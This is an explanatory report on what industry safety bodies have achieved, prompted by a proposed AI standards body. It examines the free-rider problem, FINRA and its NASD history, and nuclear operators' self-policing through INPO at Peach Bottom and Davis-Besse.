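# What industry safety bodies have achieved, from stockbrokers and nuclear power to the Partnership on AI

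## Why competing companies write safety rules together, and how to tell whether the rules work

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a safety standards body for AI modelled on the private regulator of US stockbrokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Other risky industries have had similar bodies since the 1930s, and this report examines what they achieved.

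An industry safety body is a group that companies set up to write down how its members should work safely. Self-regulation means that an industry, rather than the state, writes and applies its own rules. Some bodies consist only of companies, while multistakeholder bodies also include charities, academics and others. These groups usually start by producing a best practice, which is a written description of how a competent firm should do something. It is voluntary unless another rule makes it compulsory.

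### Motives

Companies normally gain when a competitor stumbles, but a safety failure often hurts the competitors too, because outsiders cannot see inside a plant and tend to judge the industry as a whole. When an accident at one company's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the share prices of other chemical companies fell too. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, treats an industry's reputation as a commons, a shared resource that every firm depends on but none owns.

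How far this holds depends on what outsiders can measure. Lenox argues that customers and campaigners can seldom compare one firm's record with its rivals'. If they could, a careful firm could charge more for its care and would need no group. Reliable measures are few, and campaigners may target a firm because it is large and visible, even if it is far from the worst. A company that publishes its own figures can make things worse for itself, because it becomes the only firm anyone can scrutinise.

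Fear of legislation also leads competing companies to write rules together. An industry that appears to police itself can tell lawmakers that they need not step in. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe. Associations in other industries had good reason not to impose codes, because regulating members may drive them away, and firms outside an association still enjoy much of what its lobbying wins.

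Buyers, investors and insurers have more ordinary commercial reasons to ask for proof that a firm is careful. Andrew King, a management scholar, notes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that some schemes let buyers track their long-term suppliers' progress. Membership can also help a firm with a poor record persuade a judge that it was not negligent, because it followed the same practices as everyone else.

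Firms also learn from each other. Engineers who meet to draft a code exchange what has worked and what has not, and nobody needs to enforce a safer method that also saves money. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, list this spread of useful knowledge as one way a scheme could change behaviour without penalties. Publishing a document may be enough for practices that pay for themselves, but it is less likely to be enough for practices that cost a firm more than they return.

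### The free-rider problem

Suppose that ten firms run one plant each. A precaution costs a firm $3 million and lowers the chance of an accident at its own plant by 10 percentage points. An accident at any plant costs each of the ten firms $20 million through lost trust, lost sales and new rules. The precaution therefore saves the firm $2 million on average, which is $1 million less than it costs, so a firm that considers only its own accounts will skip it. But the precaution would also save each of the other nine firms $2 million on average, so the ten together would save $20 million for the $3 million spent.

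The table gives one firm's average net gain, compared with a world in which nobody takes the precaution.

| | The other nine take the precaution | The other nine skip it |
|---|---|---|
| This firm takes it | 17 | −1 |
| This firm skips it | 18 | 0 |

Skipping is better by 1 in both columns. If all ten firms reason this way, each gets 0, when it could have had 17. The firm in the lower left corner, with its 18, is a free rider because it benefits from the group's good reputation without paying for the safety that earns it.

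A penalty can persuade the firm to comply if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds 1. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine must exceed 4. If they catch one in twenty, it must exceed 20, which is as much as an accident costs the firm. In general, if a precaution costs *c* and saves the firm itself *s*, the firm complies when *qF* is greater than *c* − *s*, where *q* is the detection rate and *F* is the fine. Better inspection can therefore substitute for heavier fines, and vice versa, up to a point.

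Real firms differ in size, which helps because larger firms have more to lose. A company that would lose 40 in an accident saves 4 by taking the precaution itself, so it does so even without the threat of a fine. King and Lenox use this reasoning, which goes back to the economist Mancur Olson, to explain why an industry's largest firms may keep a joint programme going even though they expect smaller firms to benefit without doing their share.

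Fines are harder to arrange than the arithmetic suggests. Lenox points out that a voluntary body can punish only firms that accept the punishment, because any member may resign. A firm that values membership at 2 will resign rather than pay a fine of 5. If one breach in four is detected, membership must be worth more than 4 for any fine to deter breaches. Competition law narrows the options further, since a group of rivals that fines or boycotts another company looks much like a cartel. Robert Pitofsky, as chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned in *Self Regulation and Antitrust* that self-regulation gives companies an opportunity to damage rivals they fear they cannot beat in the market. But he also thought that rigid readings of the law should not block well-meant schemes.

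A public backstop is a regulator or law that will act if the industry's own body fails. Eckert and Héritier (2007) call this the "shadow of hierarchy". It can make joint rules attractive, because a firm may prefer the cost of membership to the cost of regulation. But regulation of the whole industry would be one more shared cost, and each firm can leave it to the others to prevent it. In the example, the threat of regulation might raise the 20 to 25, but a firm's own saving would rise only from 2 to 2.5, still less than 3. A backstop works much more directly if it applies to individual firms, for instance if a company that leaves the private body has to answer to a public inspector instead.

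### Whether members can hold each other to the rules

The example assumes that firms do not talk, or that talk makes no difference. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on shared resources, gathered much evidence against this assumption. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) describes experiments in which eight people divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a common pool whose return depended on how much everybody put in. Selfish players would be expected to put a total of 64 tokens into the pool, but the group would earn the most with 36. Players who could not communicate put in more than 64. When players could talk face to face, they agreed on lower amounts and often kept their word, though nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that used the discussion to set up their own system of fines did best, earning about 90 per cent of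 the maximum.

Her field evidence supports this. Farmers in Nepal who ran their own irrigation systems kept them in better repair, shared water more evenly and grew more than farmers on government-run systems. In a related experiment in Colombia, some villagers faced an official limit on how much they could take from a forest, with only a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. They took more than villagers who had no rule but could discuss the problem.

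It is less clear how much of this applies to companies. Ostrom's players learned the group's total after each round, so they knew at once if somebody had cheated. An industry that skimps on precautions against a rare accident may notice nothing for years. Overfishing also ruins the fishers, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe plant falls on its neighbours. The farmers also appointed monitors and punished people who broke the rules, rather than relying on goodwill alone.

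Gunningham and Rees (1997) are more hopeful about industry. They argue that economists have overlooked self-regulation by studying individual firms instead of groups, and that it can be effective in at least some settings. Part of their case rests on "industrial morality", the idea that people in a trade can come to share a sense of decent conduct. Pressure from peers can be quite personal. King and Lenox describe closed meetings of chief executives at which the head of a lagging company has to sit through a comparison of its results with everyone else's.

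King and Lenox tested the two views on a chemical-industry programme that had codes, meetings and peer pressure but no outside checks, and that had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. Their study covers one programme in one country, so it does not refute Gunningham and Rees, who claimed only that self-regulation works in some places. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who expects embarrassment to be enough.

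### Who joins

Weak enforcement also affects which firms join. A firm with a bad record has the most to gain from a respectable badge, and if nobody checks, it can get the badge with very little effort. Adverse selection is the tendency of worse performers to join a scheme for this reason. Moral hazard is a related problem that arises after firms join, when a member that feels protected by the badge may put less effort into safety than before.

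Lenox sorts firms by whether they join and whether they improve. Leaders join and improve, laggards join but improve little, and free riders do neither. Loners improve without joining, sometimes because they are clean enough that membership would harm their reputation. An outsider who compares members with non-members is therefore comparing two groups that each include firms that improve and firms that do little or nothing.

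Lenox and Nash examined four trade-association programmes with data on more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Firms that polluted more were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that did not comply. Lenox presents expulsion as only a probable explanation, which seems right because four programmes can differ in many other ways. But King later summarised research across industries and reached a similar conclusion. According to his list, published by the Tuck School of Business, the more effective schemes have a direct way to punish non-compliance, often with the help of outside pressure from campaigners or government; impartial checks, often by third parties; and a forum in which members can revise the rules.

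### From a document to a regulator

The same safety instruction can have very different force depending on who, if anyone, enforces it. In an invented industry, fifty firms clean the insides of storage tanks, where bad air can kill a worker within minutes. Their association publishes a guide whose central instruction is to test the air before anyone climbs in. On its own, the guide is a best-practice document, and a firm that ignores it breaks no rule.

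If the heads of the firms announce that they will follow the guide, they have made a public commitment. Customers and journalists can complain when a firm breaks it, but nobody is responsible for checking. Under a certified standard, an auditor compares the firm's work with a fixed text and issues a certificate, which the firm can lose. A self-regulatory organisation has more power over firms. It is a private body, usually supervised by a public agency, that can punish its members and examine them even if they object.

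Legal form is only a rough guide to results, however. A certificate from a lax auditor may be worth less than a promise that a nervous customer checks every month. Four levels of influence give a more direct measure, and they serve as the yardstick for every body in the sections that follow. For the tank cleaners they might look like this:

1. **A practice is published.** The association puts its guide on its website.
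2. **Members say they follow it.** In a survey, 45 of the 50 firms report that they always test the air.
3. **Outsiders confirm that they do.** Inspectors visit all fifty firms without warning and find working gas meters and complete test records at 30.
4. **Harm falls compared with what would otherwise have happened.** Fewer workers die than would have died without the guide.

The drop from 45 to 30 is the reason for keeping the middle levels separate. The last level is by far the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened. Suppose deaths at member firms fall from 10 a year to 6. The association will probably credit its guide with saving 4 lives a year. But suppose a cheaper gas meter comes on the market in the same period, and it cuts deaths from 10 a year to 7 in a comparison group of non-member firms that are similar in size and clean similar tanks.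 The members' extra improvement is then 1 death a year, not 4.

Even that figure may misstate the guide's effect. If the firms that joined were already more safety-minded, they might have improved faster without any guide. The comparison could also hide a real benefit if the members started out less careful than other firms, or if non-members copied the guide. And with so few deaths, a difference of one a year could easily be chance.

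Researchers can deal with some of this when they have years of figures for both members and non-members. Scholars know more about chemical makers' codes than about most others, largely because American factories have to report their toxic emissions to a public database. Serious accidents are harder to study because they are rare. If a disaster happens once in several decades, an industry may go ten years without one, whether or not it has a safety body. Researchers then have to study smaller events, such as leaks, near misses and emergency shutdowns, and assume that whatever reduces those also makes the disaster less likely.

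## Brokers who police themselves under a public regulator, 1938 to today

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers, is a private organisation with powers that most industry bodies lack. Its member firms pay for it, but few could stay in business without belonging to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, oversees its work. Misconduct by brokers is much easier to count than industrial disasters, because customers make thousands of complaints a year and FINRA publishes many of them.

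### How a trade group acquired legal powers

The industry first tried a purely voluntary group, the Investment Bankers' Association of America, which investment houses founded in 1912 to raise standards in their trade. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, it had no power to enforce those standards, and many members preferred it that way. In 1933 a New Deal law invited each industry to write a code of fair competition with the government's backing. About 2,200 firms that traded "over the counter", outside the stock exchanges, approved a code for their market, and only 44 objected. The committee in charge developed examinations for salesmen. Its regional officials also tried to stop dealers from offering discounts, which helped members more than their customers.

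The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1935, but many brokers wanted to keep what they had built. The SEC wanted their help because it knew little about the market it was supposed to regulate. One of its officials wrote in 1938 that the agency had no detailed information about trade practices there, according to documents in the SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*. The two sides negotiated a bill that Senator Francis Maloney introduced, and it became law in June 1938.

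The Maloney Act let associations of brokers register with the SEC, write rules for their members and punish those who broke them. In *Regulation of the Over-the-Counter Security Markets*, a speech to brokers, Maloney (1939) said he hoped the SEC would be left with a "residual" role, dealing with outright crooks and problems the industry could not handle. William O. Douglas, the SEC's chairman when the Act passed, compared the government's part to a loaded shotgun behind the door.

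The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered under the Act in August 1939, and 2,616 firms had joined by the end of the year. Membership was voluntary, but members could trade with each other at wholesale prices, while non-members had to pay retail. The SEC Historical Society calls this a government-sanctioned cartel. In 1942 the SEC blocked an NASD minimum-capital rule that would have shut out some firms, and in 1945 it decided that the NASD had no authority to enforce agreements on minimum prices.

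Enforcement took decades to build. Unpaid officers and committee members ran the early NASD. By 1947 it had enough staff to examine a third of its members' main offices each year, but it did not hire full-time examiners for every district until 1962, when the SEC tightened its oversight. In 1963 an SEC study criticised the NASD for relying on committees and lacking professional managers. The NASD responded by raising its fees and hiring more staff, and in 1964 it appointed its first paid president. Congress made membership compulsory for most brokers in 1983. In 2007 the NASD took over supervision of New York Stock Exchange member firms and changed its name to FINRA.

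### How FINRA works

US law forbids a registered broker to trade securities unless it belongs to a registered association or trades only on exchanges of which it is a member. FINRA is the only general association of this kind (SEC, *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members*, 2023), so a firm that serves the public has to join. In the same decision, the SEC narrowed an exemption that had let some high-speed trading firms stay out of FINRA.

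Compulsory membership largely solves the problem that Lenox identified in voluntary bodies, whose members can resign to avoid a penalty. A broker that resigns from FINRA gives up most or all of its business, so it will pay almost any fine it can afford.

The industry provides most of FINRA's money. Regulatory fees on members supplied 60 per cent of its operating revenue in 2025, and the rest came from charges for particular services, such as registration, and from contract work, much of it for exchanges. FINRA must file any new fee with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. New rules go through a similar process. Members advise on drafts and sit on FINRA's board alongside public representatives, but a new rule generally needs the SEC's approval.

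The following figures come from FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

| FINRA in 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Member firms | about 3,200 |
| Registered individuals | about 630,000 |
| Staff at the end of the year | about 3,700 |
| Spending | $1.72 billion |
| Examinations of firms chosen by risk | 970 |
| Examinations and investigations with a specific cause | more than 6,500 |
| Fines | $77.6 million |
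| Restitution to customers | $17.1 million |
| Individuals suspended | 235 |
| Individuals barred | 187 |
| Firms suspended | 4 |
| Firms expelled | 1 |

Staff numbers fell from about 4,200 a year earlier, mainly because FINRA paid people to leave. The 970 risk-based examinations equal about three for every ten member firms. That is close to the share of main offices the NASD could examine in 1947, although FINRA now also monitors trading by computer.

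A regulator that keeps its fines invites the suspicion that it punishes firms for the money. FINRA's reply is that it leaves fines out of its budget and has no target for them, and FINRA (2026) maintains that it could meet its budget without imposing any. The amounts make this plausible, since the fines in the table equal less than 5 per cent of its spending. (FINRA gives a slightly lower total, $74.2 million, in its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*.)

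A firm or broker that FINRA accuses of breaking a rule can have a hearing before a panel, which may include people from other member firms. Appeals go first to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has both industry and non-industry members, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

It is hard to tell from the number of penalties whether the system works. One expulsion in a year could mean that firms behave because they fear the penalty, or that FINRA seldom uses it. The fall in disciplinary actions is equally hard to interpret. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) cites a law firm's count of 431 actions in 2025, down 22 per cent from 552 the year before, after a decade of decline.

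### Two failures

In the 1990s the NASD both ran and regulated the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers known as market makers quoted a price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it. Prices could move in eighths of a dollar, but for many shares the dealers used only even eighths, so the gap between the two prices was always at least 25 cents when it could have been 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 of these shares and immediately sold them back at the quoted prices therefore lost at least $250.

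Some dealers harassed or refused to trade with competitors who broke this convention. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had known of evidence of the convention by 1990 and had not investigated it properly. The NASD had also been lax in enforcing the rule that dealers must honour the prices they quote, and market makers had too much influence over its disciplinary work. The SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The NASD gave outsiders a majority on its board, moved regulation into a separate subsidiary, and committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and enforcement.

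The NASD had legal powers in this case but failed to use them against its most influential members until public investigators stepped in.

Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in December 2008, exposed a different weakness. Madoff's brokerage was a member of the NASD and then of FINRA, and he had once chaired Nasdaq. He also took in money to invest, sent clients statements of trades he never made, and paid withdrawals with other clients' deposits. Examiners from the NASD and FINRA visited the brokerage repeatedly and missed the fraud. FINRA told its critics that Madoff had run the scheme through his investment-advice business, which the law placed under the SEC, not FINRA. In 2009, a special committee of FINRA's board agreed that FINRA had lacked jurisdiction, but found that examiners had come across facts they should have pursued.

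The SEC, which was supposed to catch what the industry's own regulator missed, also failed, and it could not use this defence. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 but had never established whether his trades took place.

### What brokers' records reveal

FINRA runs a public website, BrokerCheck, where anyone can look up a broker's career and disciplinary history. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used it to follow about 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers at some point between 2005 and 2015. BrokerCheck has 23 categories of disclosure, and the economists counted only six as misconduct, including final criminal and regulatory cases and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award. They left out customer complaints that were pending, withdrawn or unsuccessful.

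About 0.6 per cent of advisers received a new misconduct record in an average year, and 7.28 per cent had at least one from some point in their careers. The misconduct was seldom trivial, as the median settlement was $40,000.

The records were also concentrated among relatively few people. Of the registered advisers with a misconduct record, 27 per cent had more than one. If misconduct were random, only about 2 per cent would have had a second record, given the usual 0.6 per cent chance each year and the average of 3.6 years that offenders stayed in the data after their first (1 − 0.994^3.6). Egan and colleagues compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and year, and found that past offenders were about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser.

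Employers did react to misconduct. In the following year, 48 per cent of the advisers involved left their firm, compared with 19 per cent of other advisers. But 44 per cent of those who left found another job in the industry within a year, not far below the 52 per cent who did so among leavers with no new misconduct. Out of 100 advisers with a new record, 52 stayed where they were, 21 moved to another firm and 27 left the industry. The firms that hired them tended to employ more past offenders already and were less likely to dismiss people for new misconduct.

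FINRA suspended or barred roughly 700 people in 2015, yet many repeat offenders kept working. This does not show that FINRA does no good, because the study has no comparison group of brokers without a regulator, and nobody knows how many more customers would have lost money in such a market. Egan and colleagues also found similar patterns among advisers who were registered with the SEC and owed their clients a stricter legal duty, which makes it harder to blame self-regulation in particular.

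The records are incomplete because brokers can ask an arbitrator to delete a complaint. This procedure, called expungement, is meant to clear people whom customers have accused falsely or by mistake. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting misconduct*, found 6,660 such requests between 2007 and 2016, equal to about 12 per cent of the allegations that customers and firms had made. Arbitrators granted 84 per cent of the requests they decided on the merits. Brokers with a deleted complaint were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct, so the deleted complaints evidently contained useful information.

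Honigsberg and Jacob also asked whether deletion itself leads to more misconduct. Arbitrators presumably grant the stronger requests, so brokers who win may already differ from those who lose. To separate the effect of deletion from those differences, Honigsberg and Jacob used the random list of possible arbitrators that FINRA draws up for each case. Some arbitrators are more lenient than others, so a broker's chance of winning depends partly on luck. They estimated that brokers who won a borderline case had allegations in 0.31 more later years, on average, than those who lost.

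One possible explanation is that FINRA punishes repeat offenders more heavily, and deletion resets the count. Brokers who won deletion were also 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm. The estimated increase needs some care, because much of it comes from complaints that brokers later had deleted as well. Some of these brokers may have learned how well the procedure works without treating their customers any worse.

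Meanwhile, more brokers were using expungement. A report by investors' lawyers, which InvestmentNews covered in *Securities lawyers call on Finra to halt expungement process*, counted cases in which brokers filed claims against their own firms solely to remove complaints, without naming the customer. There were 59 in 2015 and 545 in 2018. The firms often had little reason to object. FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023, and such requests now go to three randomly selected arbitrators, who must all agree.

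### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has argued for years that a private body should not have powers like these. FINRA accused it in 2019 of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022 a hearing panel ordered Alpine to leave the industry and pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine appealed within FINRA, and that October it sued, claiming that FINRA's structure was unconstitutional. While the appeal was pending, FINRA opened a fast-track case to expel the firm, alleging that it had breached an order to stop its conduct more than 35,000 times, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

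Alpine won a partial victory in November 2024, when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm through the fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, as Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains. The court relied on the private non-delegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving government power to a private body unless a public agency supervises its use. A review after the expulsion might have come too late to save the business. FINRA changed its rules to provide for SEC review before such expulsions, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's broader case.

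FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) to the Supreme Court described it as a private corporation in a centuries-old tradition of self-regulation. Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington largely accepted this view on 23 April 2026. She held that FINRA is private, so the constitutional rules for appointing government officers do not apply to it, and that the SEC supervises it closely enough to satisfy the non-delegation doctrine. She dismissed the whole complaint, but her only ruling on the claim that firms facing FINRA penalties are entitled to a jury was that Alpine had to take it directly to an appeals court, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

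Alpine planned to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Others are making similar arguments. In a disciplinary case that led to FINRA's *OHO Order 26-13* (2026), the accused party objected to both the appointment of FINRA's officials and the delegation of power to a private body.

### Which powers come from the law

A voluntary group could copy much of what FINRA does. It could charge fees, employ examiners, put outsiders on its board and publish its members' disciplinary records. Members could also sign contracts that allow it to inspect and fine them.

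FINRA has power over firms that would rather leave because Congress made membership a condition of doing business. Expulsion can therefore close a firm, whereas a company expelled from a voluntary group loses only the benefits of membership. The law also requires FINRA to enforce its own rules, which is why the SEC could censure the NASD in 1996 for failing to enforce its rules. SEC supervision gives competitors who write rules and punish each other through FINRA more protection from competition law than they would have in a private group.

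Companies that wanted the same powers, including the AI developers now considering a body on this model, would need a statute and would have to let an agency control how the body used those powers. Even when brokers could stay out of the NASD, the main reason to join depended on legislation, because the Maloney Act allowed members to deny nonmembers the wholesale price.

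## Nuclear operators who inspect each other, from 1979

Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law requires it to. INPO's inspectors spend two weeks at a time inside each plant, and the heads of all the utilities learn how every plant scored. The industry founded INPO in 1979, after an accident in Pennsylvania put the future of every reactor in doubt.

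### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from one of its two reactors. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio. The operators there dealt with it in time, but nobody made sure the operators at Three Mile Island heard about it.

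President Carter appointed the mathematician John Kemeny to lead the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The commission wanted strict standards from the federal regulator, but thought a plant could meet every regulation and still be unsafe. It therefore told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", with independent evaluations and a system for sharing operating experience.

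Four trade groups announced the plan for INPO on 28 June 1979, four months before Kemeny gave this advice, though many accounts describe INPO as the industry's response to it. In a memo to the heads of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives on Establishment of an Institute*, Mattson (1979) recorded that the planners still had to win over about 250 chief executives. Rather than rely on goodwill alone, they were also exploring a mutual insurance scheme, owned by the utilities, and expected to admit only companies that took part in INPO.

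### How INPO works

INPO writes performance objectives, which are short statements of what a well-run plant does, and guides that explain how to achieve them. The guides are only best practices, but INPO judges every plant against the objectives.

Field notes from a 1985 visit to Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, show how the inspections worked. The notes are public because the president of the company that ran the plant sent them to the NRC (Austin, 1988). One objective was for managers to monitor work at the plant and use what they saw to improve it. The evaluators found that managers observed and coached too little, and noted a related finding from 1984. They recommended that managers observe work more often and make sure staff corrected known problems. For weaknesses in the control room, they suggested using INPO's guide to the conduct of operations.

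By 2010, INPO was evaluating each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, according to the National Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more on the report. They watched crews handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, engineering and training. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

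INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Around 2010, about 40 per cent of plants had a 1, 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. At an annual conference, INPO's president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

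Between visits, INPO studies equipment failures and mistakes and posts the lessons on a private website without naming the plant. It also accredits the utilities' training programmes. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), a former NRC official said the NRC had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO.

This work takes expert staff, and INPO pays them industry-level salaries. In 2010 it had about 400 employees, including about 60 on loan, and a budget of $99 million. Utilities' contributions are based on the number of reactors they own and came to roughly $950,000 per reactor.

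### Why utilities accept it

Joseph Rees, who later defended industry self-regulation in his article with Gunningham, studied INPO's early years in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The book describes what he calls communitarian regulation, in which the members of an industry hold each other to shared standards. Its title refers to the risk that another accident at one company's plant might close everybody's. Officials told Rees that before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

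Nuclear utilities were also unusually well placed to cooperate. They were few, and most had a monopoly in their own area, so a utility could help a neighbour run its reactor better without losing customers to it. State regulators set electricity prices and could let utilities recover the cost of safety measures from customers.

Insurance gave the utilities a more direct reason to stay in INPO and earn good grades. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the mutual insurer that the utilities own, covers damage to plants, decontamination and the cost of interruptions. It can see INPO's grades and charges lower premiums for plants with good ones. A utility that leaves INPO must show NEIL how it will obtain equivalent oversight. None had tried to leave by 2010, and the National Oil Spill Commission thought that NEIL's board would quickly discuss ending the cover of any company that did.

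Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains why this might reduce harm. Insurance normally gives a firm less reason to be careful, because somebody else pays for part of the loss. It makes an industry safer only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and price differences more than make up for this. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks they are most likely to do so for catastrophes that mainly hurt people other than the firm's customers. He would prefer leading AI developers to be covered by a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual.

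NEIL is such an insurer, but its interests only partly match the public's. It pays for damage at the plant, not for harm to people nearby, and federal law limits what the utility would owe them. A premium based on NEIL's expected losses therefore understates the danger to those people.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

Peach Bottom was a test of what INPO could do when a company resisted. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter that Austin forwarded to the NRC.

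In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found clear signs of decline and told the top two executives of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric. INPO brought the next visit forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low", and wrote again after the company's managers reacted defensively. A smaller team returned in April 1986, and that month Pate met the two executives privately about an incident in which operators had mishandled the reactor's control rods. In October, INPO saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

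The NRC was worried too. It criticised the company's management in a report in June 1986, and its chairman met the chief executive in November, but the reactors kept running.

In late 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers complained to management about the operators' conduct, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

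The National Oil Spill Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting this order, but Pate, in his own letter, traces it to the engineers. The Commission also says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. If that was already the rule in 1985, it did not work at Peach Bottom, which ran for another fifteen months after INPO gave it a 5.

INPO had more influence once the plant was idle. In April 1987 it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery, at the request of the company's chief executive. The company sent its recovery plan to the NRC in August without giving the panel a proper chance to review it. Pate told a committee of the company's board that the underlying problems lay at headquarters and that any improvements were unlikely to last. The NRC also refused to accept that the trouble was confined to the plant. In September, INPO again gave Peach Bottom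 a rating of 5. At a meeting in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

In December, Pate demanded to see the notes from the company's internal investigation. The company resisted at first, then let an INPO manager read them. Witnesses had said that operators played video games and had rubber-band fights in the control room, and that on one occasion everybody there was asleep.

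Pate wrote to the board committee on 11 January 1988 that the staff's conduct was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He objected that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He sent copies for every director and asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. In April the company's new chief executive told NRC officials that the shutdown order had been necessary, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Meeting Summary* (1988).

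INPO had correctly identified the trouble more than two years before the shutdown, but private pressure in that time achieved only a temporary improvement of one grade. NEIL had arranged in 1984 to receive INPO's reports on the company's plants, but whatever premiums it charged did not change the management either. The company's peers got the changes they wanted only after the NRC had closed the plant, when Philadelphia Electric was losing money every day and needed the regulator's permission to restart.

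INPO's advice still added to the NRC's. The company had responded to the NRC by adding more people to check on the operators. Pate thought that so many checkers now weakened the managers who were supposed to be in charge, and he wanted better managers instead.

### Did plants become safer?

Plants ran better after 1979. The National Oil Spill Commission reported that automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen significantly over thirty years, and that what it called collective radiation accident rates were a sixth of their 1980s level. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core meltdown. That is encouraging, but there were too few accidents before 1979 to give a reliable rate for comparison.

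It is harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also demanded changes to equipment, training and procedures after the accident, and carried out its own inspections throughout. Operators would have learned from experience anyway. Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and concluded that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But any such estimate depends on assumptions about how the plants would have performed without INPO.

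Utilities also had a financial incentive to avoid shutdowns. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, roughly ten times what a utility paid INPO per reactor in 2010. Inflation accounts for some of the difference, but a utility that avoids one shutdown in several years still recovers its dues. The incentive grew from the late 1990s, when many states let power plants compete on price. Plants that had passed their costs on to customers now earned money only when they produced electricity.

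Unplanned shutdowns are a poor test of whether an industry will police itself when safety is expensive, because firms have a commercial reason to adopt any practice that keeps a reactor running. A harder test is whether owners will take a precaution that requires them to turn the reactor off.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a cavity the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubing and eaten away the metal. The hole was about six inches deep, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and reached the stainless-steel liner, which was all that still held in the hot, pressurised water. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, called it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three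 Mile Island.

NRC inspectors concluded that evidence of the corrosion had been present since at least 1998 and that the owner, FirstEnergy, had missed several chances to spot it. If INPO visited nearly as often then as it did later, its evaluators were at the plant at least once in those years. Public oversight failed too. The NRC had let FirstEnergy postpone a shutdown to inspect for cracks, and its regional office regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, according to notes from the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002). The NRC later fined the company more than $5 million.

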